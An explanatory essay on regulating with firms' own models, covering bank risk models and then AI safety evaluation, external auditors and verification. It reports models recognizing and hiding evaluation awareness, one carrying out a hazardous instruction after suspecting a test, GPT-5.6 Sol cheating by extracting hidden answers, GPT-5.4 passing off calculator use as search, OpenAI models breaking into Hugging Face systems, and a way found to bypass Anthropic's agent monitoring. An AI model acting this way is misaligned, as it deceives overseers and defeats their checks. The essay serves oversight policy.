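Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. Since 2007, the international Basel II rules have let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. The lower a borrower's estimated chance of default, the less capital the bank needs. Supervisors approve the models, but a large bank may have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

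German banks switched to the new method one group of loans at a time, so two banks could be lending to the same company when only one had switched the relevant group. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the bank that had switched used an estimate that affected how much capital it had to hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such pairs in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital. This reduced the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%.

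Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults. If the banks had used the actual default rates for loans under the new method, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on loans they had not yet switched to the new method, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

When a bank moved an old loan to the new method, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing figures. The underestimates were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. One explanation is that lending staff have less reason to record a bad impression of a borrower once doing so requires the bank to hold more capital. A model can then underestimate risk even if nobody enters a false number, which would make deliberate misreporting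 very hard for a supervisor to prove.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large US loans that several banks had made jointly, comparing each bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk with the median estimate among the banks that shared the loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital had the most to gain from low estimates and tended to give them. Across loan portfolios, the difference in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's capital requirement by about a third.

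Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they followed individual banks over time, and it was stronger for privately held borrowers, whose finances outsiders can less easily check. Both findings make it less likely that banks with little capital are just more optimistic.

The Basel Committee, which coordinates international bank rules, agreed in 2017 to limit how much banks can gain from using their own models. It barred the most flexible models for loans to large companies and set minimum values for some estimates. It also created an *output floor*. Suppose a bank's own models put its risk-adjusted loans at €50 billion, while the regulator's standard formula puts them at €100 billion. With a floor of 72.5%, the bank has to calculate its required capital using €72.5 billion instead of €50 billion.

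The European Union has applied these limits since January 2025. Its floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, though some transitional exceptions last longer. Britain's version is due to start in January 2027. US regulators proposed in 2023 to end the use of banks' own models for credit risk, but they did not adopt that version.

A floor reduces a bank's reward for a low estimate but doesn't make the bank estimate honestly, and it raises costs for a bank whose loans are safe. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) argue for simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every euro lent. Banks cannot reduce that requirement by adjusting a risk model, but it gives them no reason to prefer safe borrowers. It is probably best to use both kinds of rule, so that a bank gains from measuring risk well, but only up to a limit.

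### AI models that recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

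These scores show what models can recognize when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models recognize unprompted, provided that models answer honestly and the question does not distort the results. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's own traffic.

A regulator who reads a model's written reasoning can still miss evaluation awareness, because models do not always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two versions, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only those mentions would have concluded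 that awareness was falling.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that give instructions to robots and found no systematic effect on outcomes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of runs when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. If suspicion caused this difference, and the model recognized every test but never suspected one in real use, a test report of 24% unsafe behaviour would be accurate, but the rate in use would be 39%. The difference may have another cause, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one run, a model suspected a simulation, decided the testers probably wanted it to proceed, and carried out the hazardous instruction.

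Researchers can get better evidence of cause by strengthening or weakening the model's internal signals associated with recognizing a test and seeing what changes. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, this shifts safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift vary between models. A regulator therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard margin to every score.

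Developers have reported the problem themselves. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which used extreme scenarios such as blackmail, because the model showed many clear signs of recognizing that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic said that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and that the model did not always mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because of evaluation awareness. These admissions are useful, but they mean a regulator has less evidence of safety than the scores suggest.

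### Choosing and training models for a benchmark

Developers can also fit a model to a test by choosing which version to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

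Picking the best version raises a score in the same way as picking the best run. If 27 versions are equally good and chance varies their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions were not identical, so part of its gain may have been real. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they based their analysis largely on the site's data and on trials with their own private entries.

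The researchers also trained a model on data from the site. As the share of the training data that came from the site rose from zero to 70%, the model's success rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of this gain may reflect better answers to the kinds of questions visitors ask, but it does not show that the model's general ability doubled.

A developer can gain from test questions in its training data without intending to cheat, because models learn from web pages and many benchmarks are on the web. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, argues that a developer who leaves test questions in the data may score higher, while one who removes them is at a disadvantage. Gaperon's developers decided not to remove the questions. They expect better methods of detecting contamination to weaken the incentive to leave them in.

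Averaging many tests only partly protects a leaderboard from developers who train on the tests. If a model trails the leader by two points on the average of ten tests, a gain of just over 20 points on one test puts it first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows how to calculate the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a given leaderboard. Regulators could use that number to judge how far to trust a ranking.

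### Why penalties do not fix evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did. Investigators could find the code, an employee could report it, and a large enough fine could have made the scheme unprofitable. These remedies don't work when an AI model behaves differently in tests and its developer doesn't know. The developer can hand over every transcript and have an executive truthfully certify the results, but the results still won't show how the model behaves outside the tests.

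Developers can produce such a model by accident. Li and colleagues cite research showing that, during training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how testers would judge it. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of tests rose from 20% of cases to 80% during training. Neither model had an equivalent of Volkswagen's test-detecting code for an inspector to find.

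Penalties can still make developers look for the problem. A regulator could require them to measure evaluation awareness and report it next to each safety score, as Li and colleagues recommend. But a fine for a high reading would give developers a reason to measure it badly, or to train models to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the reading without making the safety score more reliable. It would be better to give the score less weight when the reading is high and ask for other evidence.

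### Unannounced tests and secret questions

Unannounced tests work well when the firm has to do something special for the test. Monitoring on random dates would stop a city from timing its warnings to match. Likewise, a regulator that tests a public AI service through an ordinary account, on a day the developer does not know, will get the same version as customers.

Even when a test is unannounced, the model can detect it from the task itself. For example, a simulated company looks artificial if it has only three employees and a secret left where the model will easily find it. Unannounced tests also come too late to inform a decision about release unless the developer gives the regulator access to the model before release.

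Secret questions prevent a model from memorizing answers and make it harder for a developer to choose training examples that closely resemble the test. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually see the questions as they arrive, so a tester needs either a binding promise that the developer will not keep them or a supply of new questions. The promise can be weak; according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI's agreement not to train on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it had funded, was only verbal.

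Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders cannot check whether a question is badly worded or its official answer is wrong. A regulator could publish questions once it has replaced them. Secrecy works better against memorization than against evaluation awareness, because a new question can look as much like an exam as an old one.

### Tests built from real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble ordinary use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. Before releasing a new model, they had it write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they counted again in the new model's real conversations.

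The simulated conversations were much harder to recognize as tests than traditional tests were. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated traffic and 5.4% of real traffic.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better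 than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, mainly because many of the rates hardly moved.

The method works better for common faults than for rare disasters. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers still need artificial scenarios for rarer dangers, and a model can most easily recognize these as tests.

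Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. An independent tester could therefore check whether a developer's forecast is roughly right, but would struggle to dispute a small difference.

### Comparing the tested model with the one in use

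Sometimes a firm releases a different model from the one that was tested. Meta's high-ranking entry on Chatbot Arena was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version that Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower.

A single product can also contain more than one model. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, it sometimes passes the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its general index. Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 would solve 60%. The combined score would be 78.4%, which is close enough to Fable 5's own score for most buyers. In a test of dangerous biology, though, the safeguards might flag nearly every task, and the score would mostly reflect Opus 4.8. A regulator therefore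 needs separate scores for the main model and the whole product.

Even when the files are identical, the regulator should compare behaviour before and after release, as the engineers did with Volkswagen's cars. It could require the developer to forecast how often a model will misbehave and then report how often it did. The two figures will never match exactly, because users change what they ask. European regulators faced a similar problem with road tests and at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. If an AI regulator had allowed forecasts to be off by a factor of five, most of OpenAI's would have passed, and the 21-fold miss would have required an explanation.

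The regulator could restrict the model until it got that explanation, without proving that anyone intended to deceive it. This would give developers a reason to improve tests that mislead them as well as the regulator. As in Ofgem's menu, a high forecast would need to carry a disadvantage, such as stricter conditions on release, or developers would inflate it. The regulator would also have to check how the developer counted, because the conversations behind both figures are private and the developer holds them.

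## What AI developers still control in an outside evaluation

Even when an outside evaluator runs the tests, the developer usually supplies the model and sets the terms. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download and test. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free *tokens*, the units of text that models process and developers normally charge for.

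The developer also decides whether to invite an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not specify what that means. They add that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

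### The model, the budget and the questions

An evaluator's results depend on which checkpoint the developer provides and which safeguards are on. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI has also given testers early checkpoints, and it let cybersecurity and biology groups test models with and without safeguards. Early access gives testers more time, but the developer may keep training the model while they work. Ideally, testers would start early and then repeat the most important tests on the final checkpoint, but they can do this only if the developer provides both checkpoints.

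The amount of computing used in a test also affects the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A tester limited to 10 million tokens would have reported a much less capable model. OpenAI sensibly recommends describing such a score as a lower bound, but a regulator would still not know how much higher the true figure is.

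Developers also advise testers on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test with its own harness, Codex. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that with its own harness, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. With Codex, the model reached that success rate only on tasks that take under an hour. The comparison was rough because METR could not use exactly the same tasks. Still, an evaluator that relied only on the developer's harness could have badly underestimated the model.

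Sometimes the developer also supplies the requests used in the test. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. The institute's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack method that worked on all of them. This is convincing evidence of a weakness, since OpenAI had no reason to choose requests that would make its safeguards look bad. Finding no jailbreak would have been less convincing evidence that the safeguards worked, because OpenAI might have chosen requests they handled well.

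### Reasoning and internal results

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why evaluators need to see more than the score. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised that figure to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. An evaluator that saw only which tasks the model had completed could not have known that it had to decide how to count cheating.

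OpenAI gave METR the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also shared such reasoning with Apollo Research, another evaluator. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in Apollo's test of whether it would deliberately underperform. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, which makes the correct answers less reassuring.

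Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Evaluators often need a developer's internal results and cannot easily tell whether they have all of them.

METR has tried to address this by asking for written assurances. It first used an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The table below summarizes some of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and adds records that could be used to check them.

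| What METR needed to know | What OpenAI told it | Records that could test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training had made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training data, reward settings and earlier checkpoints |
| Whether METR had brought out the model's full ability | OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Elicitation logs from OpenAI's own tests |
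| Whether OpenAI had contrary results | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | A complete list of internal tests |
| Whether the model could easily sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical work | Records of the model's permissions and activity |

METR said it had not verified these assurances and had assumed they were true. They are soft information, but more useful than a general claim that the model is safe, because each is specific enough for an employee to contradict or an investigator to check later. A regulator could require a senior executive to sign and submit the same list, so that the penalties for false reports would clearly apply.

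### Who decides what to publish

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

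The terms of access and publication vary even for the same evaluator. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing their approval to publish. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR removed some supporting context from that report without marking each omission. When METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

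Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) found in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is genuine, since an evaluator may learn how a company trains its models. But an evaluator cannot always give the evidence for an unwelcome finding without revealing a trade secret. If a safeguard fails because of a flaw in secret software, a report that omits the details may not persuade anyone.

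Some agreements could include an *exit clause*, which lets the developer block publication of the findings altogether. This does less harm if the evaluator may still announce that the assessment took place. Suppose 20% of assessments find a serious problem, and the developer blocks all of those reports plus 5% of the others to protect real secrets. Then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04) = 83% of blocked reports would describe a serious problem, and a regulator could respond accordingly. Nobody outside could draw that conclusion if the evaluator had to keep the assessment itself secret.

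### After a bad finding

A developer can also publish a bad finding and do nothing about it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, collects 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. It classifies 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

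Companies had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have quietly fixed some of the problems in the 86%, to avoid publicity or to keep attackers from learning about them, and the researchers would not have counted those fixes. In a 2026 pilot inside Anthropic, for instance, METR found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents, and Anthropic acted quickly on some serious ones. But a regulator relying on public documents could not have told most quiet fixes from inaction.

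To close this gap, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document and justify its response to a finding, and send this to both the evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the product and check that the correction had not caused related problems elsewhere. Both the company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential material, so the company could not cite trade secrets to keep the oversight body uninformed.

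A developer that dislikes a finding can also decline to invite the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, cannot address this. He imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose future evaluations unless his report is glowing. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure to report favorably.

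### What deeper access can reveal

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With *white-box* access, an auditor can examine the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and use them to find successful attacks more efficiently than by guessing prompts. The auditor can also train the model further to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. The paper also called for access to documents, code and internal test results, which can reveal problems that are not visible in the model itself.

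In a March 2026 pilot, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitored the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the agents' activity look as if it came from a different source, and much of it could then bypass monitoring. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Even thorough testing of the model from outside probably would not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

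METR and Redwood had less access during their investigation at OpenAI that summer. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI agreed to extra visits, which extended the work from two days to six. The investigators could then ask follow-up questions and get a more complete set of transcripts, but OpenAI decided how far to extend the work.

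Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks documents are less useful to auditors than people are. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with nothing. He exaggerates, since software can search documents, but an engineer can quickly tell an auditor which test the staff distrust.

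### The cost of letting evaluators in

Deeper access creates security risks. A remote evaluator needs login details that a thief could steal, and anyone who misused them might be able to take the model's weights, remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Having several evaluators check each other's work increases the risk. If ten evaluation organizations each had an independent 1% chance a year of a serious leak, the developer would face an almost 10% chance a year of at least one.

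METR (2026) assigns information to one of six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces leaks, but fewer colleagues can question the researchers' conclusions.

Having evaluators work on the company's premises is safer in some respects, because they can use company computers and leave sensitive material there. Courts use a similar arrangement in patent disputes, where the other side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies. But evaluators on site may overhear things unrelated to their task, so developers could ask them not to join a competitor for a time, much as certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

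Outside evaluation also carries a legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a data breach, and an AI developer might fear that an evaluator's notes would become evidence against it. As long as access is voluntary, careless developers can avoid this risk by refusing all evaluators, which leaves careful developers to bear it. Compulsory access would at least expose them all to the same risk.

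### Conditions for evaluators inside companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would host outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Amodei said evaluators could publish their findings, and that Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, doubted that the distinction would hold, and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

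More than 100 people signed an open letter on September 18 that set out the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says evaluators should have full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods, their access and the terms they accepted. It also says each company should host several evaluation organizations with different expertise and let them reveal where they disagree. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) adds that the letter asks for the same access to systems, data and tools as internal assessors, access to the company's board, and protection from retaliation.

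These conditions would address many of the choices described above. Equal access would help evaluators find a better harness or an embarrassing internal result, and disclosure of the terms would let readers judge what an evaluator might have missed. The forum includes organizations that would do the evaluations, so they would benefit if companies accepted the idea. But an evaluator that only wanted the business would have little reason to ask for conditions that could put companies off.

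In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI could still widen access in a later phase, but any promise to do so would also be voluntary.

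If developers choose when evaluators visit, they may pick times when they expect good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a continuous presence, with public reports at least every three months. US regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Evaluators who stay on site may befriend the people they are supposed to criticize. Their employer could reduce this risk by rotating them or having colleagues elsewhere review their findings.

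Testing a model from inside the company might affect the results. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account should repeat some tests through an ordinary one.

### Models that never leave the company

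Outside tests usually take place shortly before a model's public release. A developer can avoid them by not releasing the model, even if its staff and AI agents use it every day to write code and run experiments.

Some problems may also be visible only during training. A model might begin to plan against its instructions, then learn to stop writing such plans down. An evaluator could miss this by testing only the finished model, but would see the signs appear and then vanish by also testing earlier checkpoints. Developers could provide access to these checkpoints with fairly little effort, because evaluators can test them while training continues.

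METR examined some internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. The four companies involved took part voluntarily and answered detailed questions about how they used and monitored the models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But each developer writes its own summary, and the law doesn't give the office a right to test the models.

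An agreement could require the developer to call in evaluators whenever an internal model becomes much more capable or gets new permissions. Evaluators would then depend on the developer to report these changes, because most are invisible from outside. An evaluator permanently on site would be more likely to notice them. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

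### Legal powers to demand access

The European Union has the clearest powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, evaluate a model when those documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine.

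Before using these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. This could help officials ask better questions, but it would also give the developer notice. In March 2026, the Commission published draft rules for such proceedings. In its response, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, cited research showing that outside evaluators can typically only send a model questions and cannot examine its weights or internal activity. It warned that this weakens the evaluations and people's confidence in them. If the AI Office accepted the same limited access out of habit, it would make little use of its legal power.

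The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a developer places on the EU market. Its introductory text suggests that purely internal use can fall outside the rules, but also says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could therefore dispute the AI Office's authority over a model that only its own staff use. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, so officials may at least learn that a large model exists.

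*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AISI, describes how the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. But the institute cannot compel a developer to give it a model, so Britain relies on cooperation. Developers have reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and good relations with a government. Those reasons are weakest when a developer expects the institute to find something that would delay a release.

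In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing agreements with developers are also voluntary, as is the White House testing framework that supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the White House process is secret. The administration does not plan to reveal which companies the framework covers, what criteria it applies or who gets early access to the models, and it will not publish the reasons for its decisions. Outsiders would have to trust both the company and the government, and could suspect favouritism whether a model passed or failed.

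ARI (2026) and other groups also asked the President to publish the framework. Their argument is persuasive, although keeping the framework secret does not stop officials from learning what they need. Secrecy mainly stops outsiders from noticing if officials used a weak test or accepted a poor choice of checkpoint. Londoño notes that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, so a company may hesitate to decline a nominally voluntary test.

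### Proving that a stated test ran on a stated model

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet usually has to trust that the developer has provided access to the right model. The evaluator also has to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train the model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations of secret commercial models need to protect the privacy of both sides.

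A *secure enclave* could help. This is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. An evaluation could work as follows:

1. The developer gives the regulator a cryptographic hash of the model, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator does the same for its questions.
2. Both load their files into the enclave in encrypted form.
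3. The hardware measures the software it is running and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
4. The software checks both hashes, runs the test, and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

The regulator can then check the signature to confirm that the stated questions went to the stated model, without seeing the questions or the model. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated such an audit with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Auditing a frontier model this way is harder because the model runs on many chips at once, and the protection has to cover every chip and the connections between them.

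MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), summarizing a report on such "double-blind" evaluations, explains that hardware alone is not enough. An enclave normally protects one customer from an untrustworthy cloud company, but here two users of the same machine have to be protected from each other. If they can agree in advance on public software for the enclave to run, each can check that it will not leak their secrets. They cannot check this when each side has to add secret software of its own, such as the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it. One possible solution is to seal each side's code in a separate compartment and make public only the software that passes messages between them.

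Enclaves are also vulnerable to people who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server hardware. A developer that tests a model in its own data centre has that physical access. The regulator could require the test to run on a machine in a neutral location, or inspect the developer's machine and fit it with tamper-evident seals.

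Signed logs make it harder to report results selectively. Each entry records a test run and includes a hash of the previous entry, so deleting or changing one breaks the chain. If a developer runs a test ten times and reports only the best result, the other nine remain in the log. The regulator needs to receive the latest hash regularly, or the developer could rewrite the whole chain. The log covers only the machines connected to it, so a developer could still run practice tests on others.

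A *zero-knowledge proof* would rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer would prove that a model with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing the model's weights. These proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, and proving all of them at that speed would be impractical. A regulator could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers after the developer had committed to all of them. If the developer had used a different model for 5% of the answers, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those answers.

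With any of these methods, a regulator could be almost certain which model took which test and still learn little about how dangerous the model is. The proof would be just as valid if the harness was poor, the budget was too small or the model recognized the test.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a version of Claude nicknamed Hacker-Opus, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A cryptographic proof could have confirmed that Anthropic ran those tests on that exact checkpoint and reported the results correctly, but someone still had to think of trying the simulated attack to find the problem.
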